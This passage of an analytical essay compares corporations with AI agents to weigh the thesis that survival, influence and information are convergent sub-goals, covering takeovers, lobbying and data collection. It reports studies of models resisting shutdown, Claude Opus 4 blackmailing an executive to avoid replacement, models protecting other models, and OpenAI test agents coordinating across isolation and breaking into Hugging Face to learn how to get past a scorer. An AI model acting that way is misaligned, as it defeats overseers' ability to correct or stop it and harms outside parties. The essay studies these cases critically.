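Bankruptcy and liquidation account for only 8%, though some companies that were listed under "other" or left the lists may also have failed. After a merger, the factories usually stay open and most of the staff come to work the next day, but the company can no longer make its own decisions. Whether it "survived" therefore depends on whether we care about its assets or its independence, much as an AI's survival depends on whether we care about one running copy or all of them.

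Daepp and colleagues also found that a company's risk of dying hardly depended on its age. This counts against the view that selection leaves us with companies that are good at surviving. Imagine a market in which half of the companies have a 5% chance of dying each year and the other half have a 15% chance. The average risk among surviving companies starts at 10% and falls to about 6% after 20 years, because most of the weaker companies have gone. If real companies differed this much and the differences lasted, old companies should be noticeably safer than young ones. Perhaps they differ less than that, or a company that is fit for one decade is often unfit for the next. But Daepp and colleagues allow that there may be more very long-lived companies than a constant risk would predict.

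A half-life of ten years means that about 7% of companies disappear each year. The paperclip agent would gain almost nothing by saving if it faced that risk, because a 7% annual chance of losing everything would roughly cancel a 7% return. It can still make sense for shareholders to let companies save, because they are paid when a company is sold and most own shares in more than one.

### Poison pills and the Revlon rule

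A buyer normally has to offer shareholders more than the market price. Jensen reports that buyers who took public companies private in the 1980s paid over 50% more on average. If survival is only a means to profit, a company should give it up for a price like that. A merger on good terms is therefore no evidence against the thesis, and it would be stranger for a company whose goal was profit to turn down every offer.

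Since the 1980s, directors have often used a poison pill to turn down takeover offers. The pill is a rule that lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder owns more than a set proportion of the company. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder has bought 20 of them. If the other shareholders buy one new share for $5 for each of the 80 they hold, the company ends up with 180 shares and an extra $400, so each share is worth about $7.78. The bidder's stake falls from 20% to about 11% of the company, and its value falls from $200 to about $156. Bidders almost never trigger a pill deliberately, and instead negotiate with the board or try to replace it.

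A poison pill can protect shareholders from a low bid or directors from losing their jobs. In 2011 a Delaware judge allowed Airgas, an American supplier of industrial gases, to keep its pill in place against a bid of $70 a share. Air Liquide bought the company five years later for $143 a share. In this case the directors defended the company's independence and also got a much better price for it, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2011.

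Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, limits such defences by law. In 1985, the cosmetics company Revlon used a pill against Pantry Pride, a bidder its board disliked, and then agreed to sell itself to a friendlier buyer on terms that obstructed Pantry Pride's bid. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Revlon, saying its directors had turned from "defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers". That ruling is the source of the duty Kuipers describes, to get shareholders the highest price once a sale is inevitable.

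Under the Revlon rule, the company's continued existence has no value of its own in the final decision, though the rule doesn't oblige a board to put its company up for sale. Delaware law treats survival as a means, even if the people whose jobs depend on it see it as an end in itself.

### Outliving a purpose

Bostrom expected agents to protect their final goals as well as their survival, but some organisations seem to change their goals to survive.

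The best-known example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for much of the research that led to Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into use in 1955. The sociologist David Sills studied its volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), when the end of polio was in sight. Many of them valued the organisation for more than its work on polio, and Sills thought it could take up a new cause. In 1958 it announced that it would turn to other illnesses, including birth defects, and it still exists today.

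The foundation had almost achieved its goal, so there was little left to protect. An agent that valued survival only as a means to that goal would then have had no more use for it, and could have shut down. The foundation instead kept its fundraisers, local branches and famous name, and looked for something else to do with them. Perhaps the foundation's survival had become an end in itself for the people who worked there. Or perhaps they had always wanted to help sick children, and polio was just the first way of doing so. The second explanation fits Bostrom's account, which shows how hard it is to test a claim about final goals when an organisation's official goal may not be its real one.

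For-profit companies are an easier case. Nintendo began by making playing cards in 1889, and Berkshire Hathaway was a textile company before Warren Buffett turned it towards insurance and investment. If their final goal was profit, neither company gave it up, since cards and textiles were only ways of making money. If Berkshire Hathaway's final goal was instead to make cloth, it gave up that goal when its last mills closed in 1985. Profit seems the better description, because Buffett controlled the company and wanted a good return.

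### AI agents and shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about when an agent would resist being switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains it with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under Thornley's conditions, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better by carrying on, and will cause it to be pressed if it expects to do better by being shut down.

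For example, an agent might have ten maths problems left and want only to solve them. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 90% chance that someone will press it, so the agent will solve one problem on average. If it can reduce that chance to 10%, it will solve nine on average. By contrast, a profit-seeking company that receives a very good takeover offer should accept it, because its owners will do better if it ceases to exist as an independent company.

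One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares whether it has interfered with the shutdown button only because of what happens as a result, but agents needn't be like that. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting he has found on a walk, but he drops it when Thorstad asks. His preferences after a request differ from his general preferences. An AI agent could similarly prefer to finish its maths problems unless someone tells it to stop.

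Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether current models are like this. By Thorstad's account, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems, one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

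The researchers then told the models in advance to let themselves be shut down. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. That rate fell to 2% only after they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much from this about catastrophe. The task was harmless, the evidence came from a single study of one task, most of the resistance after the new instructions came from one model, and better instructions can remove the behaviour. The last point rests on work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. When the team told three leading models that shutdown took priority and also explained how to comply, resistance disappeared completely. It was also absent when the team told the models that they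 would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

The same team sent the shutdown request after the models had handed in their answers, and every model complied every time. If the models had valued survival for its own sake, finishing the maths should have made no difference. Gemini also often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. So the experiment is weak evidence that models value survival in this way, and DeepMind's results are fairly strong evidence that, in this setting, they mostly didn't.

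The thesis of instrumental convergence doesn't require AI systems to value survival for its own sake. Omohundro's chess robot resists the engineer who would unplug it because it can't win while unplugged, and it would have no such reason after its last game. A model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its maths does so for the same kind of reason. "It was only trying to complete its task" is therefore an objection to the claim that the model has a survival instinct, but not to the claim that survival is a convergent sub-goal.

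People who accept all of these results still disagree about where a model's goals come from. If they come from the user's instructions, the user can add that shutdown comes first, and the model will have no reason to resist. If training has given a model a goal that it carries from one task to the next, an extra sentence in the instructions may not be enough. The maths experiment can't settle this because it didn't test a goal from training against a clear instruction to shut down, except perhaps in Grok 4, where such a goal might explain the resistance. Thorstad is right that one model out of 13 doesn't make resistance widespread, but it does show that a plain request sometimes isn't enough for a model that a leading company has released.

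His point about harmless tasks is stronger. A model that won't stop in the middle of a maths test might still stop if carrying on would kill people, since a catastrophe would badly set back many of the goals it could have. To find out, researchers would have to test models on tasks where carrying on appears to do serious harm.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether models value survival for its own sake. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and several other models often threatened to expose him. In one version, the researchers gave the model no particular goal and said that its replacement would share its goals, but most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that valued survival only as a means should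 have had little reason to object to such a replacement, as Bostrom argued about copies of software.

In some of their reasoning, the models questioned whether the replacement really had the same goals, which would be an ordinary instrumental reason. In other cases they simply stated that self-preservation mattered. They may also have been continuing a story with a fairly obvious plot, given an affair, a deadline and an incriminating email. All three explanations could be partly true.

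Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models running. This behaviour is even harder to explain as a means to an end, because protecting another model usually doesn't help a model with its own task. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human tendency to protect others, learned from human data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation is closer to the copying that makes companies alike than to planning. If either also explains how models respond to their own shutdown, some of what looks like a convergent sub-goal is imitation, and we couldn't infer from it that an agent with very different training would behave the same way.

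### AI agents in business

Researchers have also put models in charge of simulated businesses, where capital and survival should both matter. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave each model a vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The model had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over roughly two thousand messages.

Models often did well for a while and then lost track of what was happening. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent someone to restock the machine before its orders had arrived. When this failed, it looked for a support team that didn't exist, warned an imaginary executive team of imminent collapse, and gave formal notice that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, so the model sent an urgent complaint about unauthorised charges.

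The model closed its business over a late delivery, which an agent that reliably sought survival would not have done. But the closure is mainly evidence of confusion, since the model seems to have believed that the business had already failed. The model is also old by now, and newer tests are much more demanding. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts for a simulated year, and in a related test several agents compete, each with one machine. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) puts a model in charge of online stores and has it negotiate with suppliers.

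Better scores on these tests would show that models can run a business, but not that they seek money as a convergent sub-goal. E-Commerce Bench describes all tests of this kind as judging the agent by its accumulated balance. Money is therefore the goal the researchers assigned, and a model that accumulates it is following instructions. The same problem arose earlier with Omohundro's description of corporations as agents whose only goal is acquisition.

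A more useful test would give the agent a different goal, such as keeping an office supplied with fresh fruit without making a loss, and see whether it built up a large balance anyway. Researchers could also tell an agent to earn $1,000 and check whether it stopped there. To test survival, they could tell it to make as much money as possible, then offer to buy the machine for more than it could earn. If the agent was staying in business only to make money, it should sell, as Revlon's directors had to.

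## Lobbying and influence over the rules

A company that wants to keep its money and stay in business has a reason to influence the people who write the rules. One way is lobbying, which means contacting officials to influence their decisions, or paying someone else to do it. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 also counts the research and planning behind each contact as lobbying, and it requires anyone who lobbies on a significant scale to report the cost and the issues.

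Writers who compare corporations with AI agents liken lobbying to an AI agent influencing the people who can constrain it. Kuipers points out that a corporation that cares only about avoiding punishment may lobby to change an inconvenient law, or break it and treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

Lobbying is a mild form of influence, though. The company tries to persuade legislators but leaves the decision to them, and the public can look up how much it spent. An AI agent would be doing much the same if it wrote its developer an honest memo asking for more computing time. People worry about agents that would lie in the memo or use threats, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. So lobbying may help show whether agents seek influence over their overseers, but not how far they would go to get it.

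### Most firms don't lobby

Few firms lobby, even though influence may be useful to almost all of them. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014) followed 3,260 publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006, and only 10% lobbied in any of those years. Those that did had about four times the sales of the rest. A company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next, and in a typical year 96% of the money spent on lobbying came from companies that had also lobbied the year before. The researchers found evidence that the difficulty of getting started keeps firms from lobbying, and also keeps those that have started from stopping.

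A company new to lobbying has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business, learn complicated rules and get to know the right politicians. Suppose this costs $500,000, and that lobbying then costs $250,000 a year and is worth $400,000 a year. A company that already lobbies gains $150,000 a year by continuing. A newcomer is $350,000 worse off after the first year and needs four years to come out ahead, so it won't start lobbying if it expects to need the politicians only once.

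Kerr and colleagues studied how companies' lobbying changed after a sharp cut in the limit on H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. The limit fell in 2004 because an earlier law had expired. Companies that were already lobbying about other things shifted their efforts to the visas. But the cut didn't bring new companies into lobbying, even among those that depended heavily on the visas.

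Influence would have helped the companies that stayed out, but probably not enough to justify the cost. The companies that shifted their efforts look like planners, since they took up a new issue once it mattered to them. The 92% is harder to interpret, because a company's own lobbyists have jobs to protect and may keep finding reasons to lobby after it has stopped being worthwhile.

The 10% figure also understates how many companies seek influence, because small firms often lobby through associations. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said on its website that 96% of its members had 100 employees or fewer. Associations of firms made up 15% of the 2,000 biggest lobbying organisations in the data that Kerr and colleagues used.

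### Why there is so little money in politics

Total spending on lobbying is surprisingly low. Bloomberg Government puts federal lobbying in 2025 at about $5.3 billion. According to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*, that year probably matched or beat the 2009 record, even after adjusting for inflation. The article adds that precise totals are hard to compile because clients and lobbying firms sometimes report the same payment. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so lobbying costs less than a tenth of 1% of the budget, and the budget doesn't include what regulations cost companies.

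In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock raised a similar puzzle about campaign contributions, which were small compared with the value of the policies at stake. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the puzzle still held. Defence firms and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. On one estimate, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry saved its subsidy in a 1985 vote. The subsidy was then worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar contributed.

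If such bargains were common, companies would compete for them. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee, which companies had to use to give money to federal candidates. Only 4% of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates were close to the $10,000 legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign contributions buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress, and about three-quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also analyzed votes that mattered to the Chamber of Commerce, and found no detectable effect when they compared each legislator's votes over time. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave about $115 each, so politicians could usually manage without any particular company's money. Ansolabehere and colleagues think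 people give to politics much as they give to charity, because they like to take part.

This explains low contributions better than it explains low spending on lobbying. In 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on contributions through their committees, so they presumably expected more from it. But Ansolabehere and colleagues remarked that there was surprisingly little evidence that lobbying influenced policy either.

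Low spending could therefore mean that companies have little use for influence, or that they want it badly but have no reliable way to buy it. The comparison with $7 trillion also exaggerates the puzzle, since no lobbyist could hope to redirect most of the money the government spends on pensions, health care and interest.

### Fifty firms and one rule

Companies may also spend little because each hopes that another will pay. Imagine an industry of 50 equal firms facing a rule that would cost them $100 million in total. A lobbying campaign would cost $10 million and make the rule 20 percentage points less likely. The campaign is worth $20 million to the industry, or $400,000 to each firm.

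| Who pays for the campaign | Cost to each payer | Gain to each payer |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 50 firms | $10m | $0.4m |
| All 50, through an association | $0.2m | $0.4m |
| A monopolist that owns the whole industry | $10m | $20m |

No firm will pay for the campaign alone, though all 50 would be better off if they shared the bill. Sharing is difficult because each firm can gain by leaving the association. If the campaign's effect is proportional to its budget, a firm that leaves saves its $200,000 share and makes the rule 0.4 percentage points more likely, at an expected cost to the firm of only $8,000. This is the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Associations can reduce it by giving members something that outsiders don't get, such as legal advice or a discount on insurance.

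A large firm may pay for the campaign alone. If one firm would bear 60% of the rule's cost, the campaign is worth $12 million to it, so it will spend the $10 million even though its rivals benefit without paying. This fits the finding that lobbying firms are unusually large, although large firms can also afford the start-up costs more easily.

Influence over the rule would help each of the 50 firms, but none of them seeks it, so the usefulness claim is true in this case and the pursuit claim is false. Their inaction doesn't mean they are indifferent to the rule, because they would act at once if they merged.

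Many copies of one AI agent could resemble either the 50 firms or the monopolist, depending on the copies' goals. For example, a developer might limit its model's computing time, which would lose 50 copies a total of 100 hours of work. One copy could spend 10 hours on a memo that makes the limit 20 percentage points less likely, saving the group an average of 20 hours. If the copies share the goal of getting all the work done, any of them has a reason to write the memo. If each copy's goal is only to finish its own task, writing the memo would take a copy 10 hours and save it an average of 24 minutes.

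Copies that share a goal in this way have no free-rider problem, so the restraint of the 50 firms is a poor guide to how the copies would behave. Copies with separate goals would need something like a trade association, though they might coordinate more easily than firms do. Either way, one copy's restraint wouldn't show that influence was of no use to the copies.

### Lobbying for regulation

Firms sometimes want more rules. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. He pointed out that the American airline regulator hadn't let any new major airline start since 1938. Similarly, butter producers had an interest in restrictions on margarine.

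Even a costly rule can be good for some of the firms that have to follow it. A safety test that costs $5 million a year is a small expense for a firm with $1 billion in sales, but it would put a firm with $10 million in sales out of business. The large firm can then take over the small firm's customers. If it gains more than $5 million a year from all the small firms that close, it has a financial reason to lobby for the test.

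Firms share the sub-goal of influencing the rules, and they may use that influence to get more regulation. An AI agent might likewise favour tight restrictions on a competing agent, or support a weak form of oversight to avoid a stronger one. Comparing a firm that lobbies against regulation with an AI agent that resists control is therefore too simple.

Putting it this way makes the thesis more accurate but harder to refute. If lobbying for a rule and lobbying against it both support the thesis, only firms that don't lobby when it would be worth the cost count against it. To identify those firms, we would need to know what lobbying could have achieved, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

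### The AI developers

The chipmaker Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each declared record spending on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Older technology companies reached this level of spending earlier. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). In the first quarter, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, which Fortune (2026) calculates is more than one for every two members of Congress.

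Tullock would still have found these sums small. Nvidia spent about $6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, roughly one dollar for every million dollars of its market value.

Declared spending is poor evidence of what a company wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing can name a topic without saying which side the company took. For example, OpenAI's filing covered AI safety oversight, but the company could have been asking for more oversight or less.

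AI companies' public positions are more informative. They tried and failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). In 2025, trade associations for large technology companies opposed California's SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which became law.

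Developers have backed two other California bills. SB 813 proposed independent organisations that could certify AI systems as safe, and AB 1405 proposed standards and a public register for AI auditors. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

Much of the political money isn't in the lobbying figures. Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who favour strict state laws on AI, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. That donation was more than three times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

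A follower of Stigler can explain most of this as self-interest. The companies had already asked Congress to replace stricter state laws, and a national law might do that. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits. OpenAI called for national rules less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. New rules may have seemed likely anyway by then, and OpenAI could gain by helping to write them. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who thinks the lobbying has been as much about winning government support for the industry as about deterring regulation.

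Sincere concern could lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a developer values a safety test at $500 million for the harm it would prevent. If the developer tests alone, it will lose $1 billion in sales to rivals that release their models sooner. If every developer has to test, it will lose only $100 million. The developer won't test voluntarily, but it has reason to lobby for a law that makes everyone test. A developer that cares nothing about the harm will lobby for the same law if the law costs its rivals enough.

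A better test is whether a company supports a rule that burdens it more than its competitors. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic can't have supported it mainly to keep start-ups out. But Anthropic was already publishing much of what the law requires, so compliance probably cost it less than some of its large rivals. Anthropic's support for strict controls on selling advanced chips to China is even less informative, because the controls hurt its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, has argued against them. Both companies may believe their arguments, but neither has had to give up anything by making them.

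The desire for profit and the desire for safe AI probably both motivate developers' lobbying, in proportions that vary from person to person. The mix matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust a company's advice about regulation. It matters less to the thesis of instrumental convergence, because influence is useful for either goal. For example, Leading the Future and Public First Action want opposite things from Congress, and both pay for election campaigns.

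Trade unions and universities don't exist to make a profit, but they lobby too. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a study which found that lobbying got universities more federal money if they had a local representative on the committee that allocates it. Lobbying by such different organisations is better evidence for convergence than lobbying by oil companies and toymakers, whose final goals differ less. But people run all of these organisations, and they may have learned from each other that important institutions should lobby in Washington.

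### How persuasive AI systems are

Firms have to hire people to make their case, but an AI agent could make its own, and by 2026 AI systems were very good at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

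The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, they moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, they still lost by 4.1 points.

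The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mostly from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

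The results carried over to small amounts of real money. Each person in the last experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A temporary effect would be enough for an agent that needed a single favourable decision, but an agent that needed lasting support would have to keep making its case. Overseers may also be harder to persuade than survey participants, since they can take advice and hear from the other side.

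The study supports the usefulness claim because it shows that an AI agent could gain some influence just by talking to people. It does not support the pursuit claim, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade.

Researchers could test a model's motive by giving it an ordinary task, letting it learn that its overseer may soon restrict it, and asking it for a neutral briefing on the proposed restriction. They could then ask for the same kind of briefing on a restriction of an unrelated system. If the model argued harder against the restriction on itself, and only when that restriction would obstruct its task, it would be seeking influence as a means to an end without being told to.

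An AI system doesn't need such a motive to increase the influence of the firms that use it. If AI reduced the cost of the campaign against the industry's rule from $10 million to $300,000, any of the 50 firms would gain $100,000 by paying for it alone, so the free-rider problem would no longer protect the rule. But the rule's supporters could use the same tools, and Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. They also warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for.

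## Customer data and the value of information

A lobbyist wants to know which legislators are undecided, and a toymaker wants to know which games children will like. There is a fairly simple proof that information can be valuable to decision-makers with any goal.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal decision-maker's choice. Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits Leonard Savage's 1954 work for the idea, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

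Suppose the toymaker has designed a board game. If children like it, the company will make £10 million, and if they don't, it will lose £8 million. The chances are equal, so launching the game blind is worth

$$\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(-8)=1,$$

or £1 million on average. If the company could find out first, it would launch the game only if children liked it, and would otherwise lose nothing:

$$\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(0)=5.$$

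The information is therefore worth at most £4 million. Once the firm has spent the money and the game is in the shops, learning that children hate it can't improve that decision, though it may help with the next game.

Real market research is less reliable. A survey that is right 75% of the time is worth £1.75 million, because the company will cancel the game after a bad result and avoid most of the losses. A survey that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the game would make £100,000 on average, so the company would launch it either way.

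The general proof compares choosing an act $a$ after seeing some evidence $e$ with choosing it before:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,EU(a\mid e).$$

Here $EU(a\mid e)$ is the expected value of act $a$ given evidence $e$. The left side can't be smaller than the right, because someone who has seen the evidence can always ignore it and do what they would have done without it.

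The proof doesn't depend on what the decision-maker wants, so it is a very strong argument that information is useful to agents with many different goals. It doesn't show that these agents will pursue information, because collecting it usually takes resources and, under the theorem, its value can be zero.

There are also apparent exceptions. The standard reply, as Wheeler describes it, is that they all involve a hidden cost of learning. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the conclusion as usually stated is plainly false, and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that looking doesn't change the results of the available acts. A carmaker that tests its brakes and finds a fault may be worse off than one that never tested them, if a court will punish it more severely for having known.

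The theorem also doesn't imply that there is any particular information everyone should want. Money is useful to both the toymaker and an oil company, but the oil company has no use for children's opinions of board games. Agents with different goals may all seek information and still have little interest in the same facts.

### The demand for more data

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that some firms are under pressure to extract ever more data about people. Her main example is Google, which at first used records of people's searches to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, its investors wanted profits, and it began to use the records to predict which advertisements people would click on. Zuboff calls data beyond what a firm needs to improve its service "behavioural surplus". Firms that sell predictions compete on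 accuracy, so she thinks they must keep collecting more data and more kinds of it, from people's locations to what they do at home. In her account, they eventually try to influence behaviour too, because this makes it easier to predict.

Good's theorem helps explain why such firms might want so much more data than the toymaker does. The toymaker makes a few large decisions a year, and most of what it learns after a launch comes too late to use. An advertising company makes a new decision every time it shows someone an advertisement, so there is always another decision that the data might improve. The same percentage improvement is also worth more to a larger firm. A 0.1% increase in revenue is worth $200 million to a company that sells $200 billion of advertising, but $1,000 to a shop that sells $1 million of shoes.

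Zuboff describes data as a means to advertising revenue, which makes it a sub-goal. But she attributes the demand for it to competition and to a particular way of making money, selling predictions. This explains why some profit-seeking firms want data, but it gives little reason to expect the same of an agent that doesn't sell predictions.

### Improving, selling and excluding

Firms also want data for purposes that have little to do with making better choices. Suppose a company that makes fitness watches has millions of customers' heart-rate records. It could use them to measure sleep more accurately, sell them to a life insurer, or keep them from a start-up that needs similar records to build a competing watch.

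Only using the records to improve the watch fits Good's theorem directly. If the company sells the records, it exchanges them for money and needn't learn anything from them. The insurer makes the better-informed choices. If the company keeps the records to exclude the start-up, it gains from someone else's ignorance. Once its own watch was finished, it might be just as well off if every copy of the records disappeared.

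Firms have done all of these things. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the carmaker General Motors of collecting drivers' locations and details of their driving, such as hard braking, and selling them to companies that supplied insurers, so selling data isn't confined to technology companies. In September 2025 the judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search, ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors. Such an order makes sense only if the data helps to keep competitors out.

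An AI agent could want data for the same range of reasons. If it gathered a customer's records to do its task better, Good's theorem would explain why. If it sold them to pay for computing time, it would be seeking resources. If it hid them from its developer, it would be benefiting from its overseer's ignorance, which is closer to seeking influence.

### What more data is worth

How much a firm's choices improve with more data is partly a question of statistics. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's forecasts of how many units of each product it would sell. In theory, forecasts should improve with a longer sales history for each product and with more similar products to learn from. The error from each source should shrink with the square root of the amount of data. If 25 weeks of sales gave a certain error, halving it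 would take 100 weeks, and halving it again would take 400.

Longer histories improved Amazon's forecasts, with diminishing returns, but adding products to a category made almost no difference in most cases. The forecasts also improved over the years in ways that neither kind of data explained, which Bajari and colleagues suggest was due to better models and technology. So at least in this case, hiring statisticians might have improved predictions more than collecting more data.

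This doesn't refute Zuboff, because the study is about products and she writes about people. Amazon can forecast how many kettles it will sell without knowing much about anyone. Diminishing returns also don't show that a large firm will stop collecting data, since a tiny improvement may still be worth more than the data costs.

Changes in the cost of holding data are therefore informative. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made personal data more expensive to hold. Firms had to protect it better, keep records of its use and delete it when customers asked. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a large cloud-computing company's records to compare European firms with similar American ones. It estimated that two years after the law took effect, the European firms were storing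 about 26% less data and doing about 15% less computing than they would have without it. The pattern appeared in software, services and manufacturing.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law increased the cost of data by 22% on average. If firms cut back only because of this increase, most of the data they gave up must have been worth at most about 22% more than it had cost to hold. The firms seem to have used less data when its price rose, as they might with electricity. That fits the ordinary account of a sub-goal, which an agent pursues only as far as the benefit justifies the resources used.

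But the 22% comes from an economic model of how firms combine data and computing. Firms may also have deleted some data, however valuable, because the law forbade keeping it. The records measure data only in gigabytes, so they don't show whether it was a customer's medical history or an old backup. Most importantly, the study leaves out multinational companies, including those that most concerned Zuboff. Larger firms within the study had smaller cost increases, so the biggest collectors of data may have had less reason to cut back.

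### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents went much further to get information than most firms would. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained private data from its internal systems.

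OpenAI initially said that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the same before she helped to investigate.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In August, their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how OpenAI was scoring the test. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without using the specified flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they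 had got the text. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using the check. The agents could have handed in the text and passed. This is an extreme example of the value of information, since one true sentence about the scorer would probably have helped the agents more than anything on Hugging Face's servers.

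### What the agents wanted

To study motives, the investigators had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
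| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

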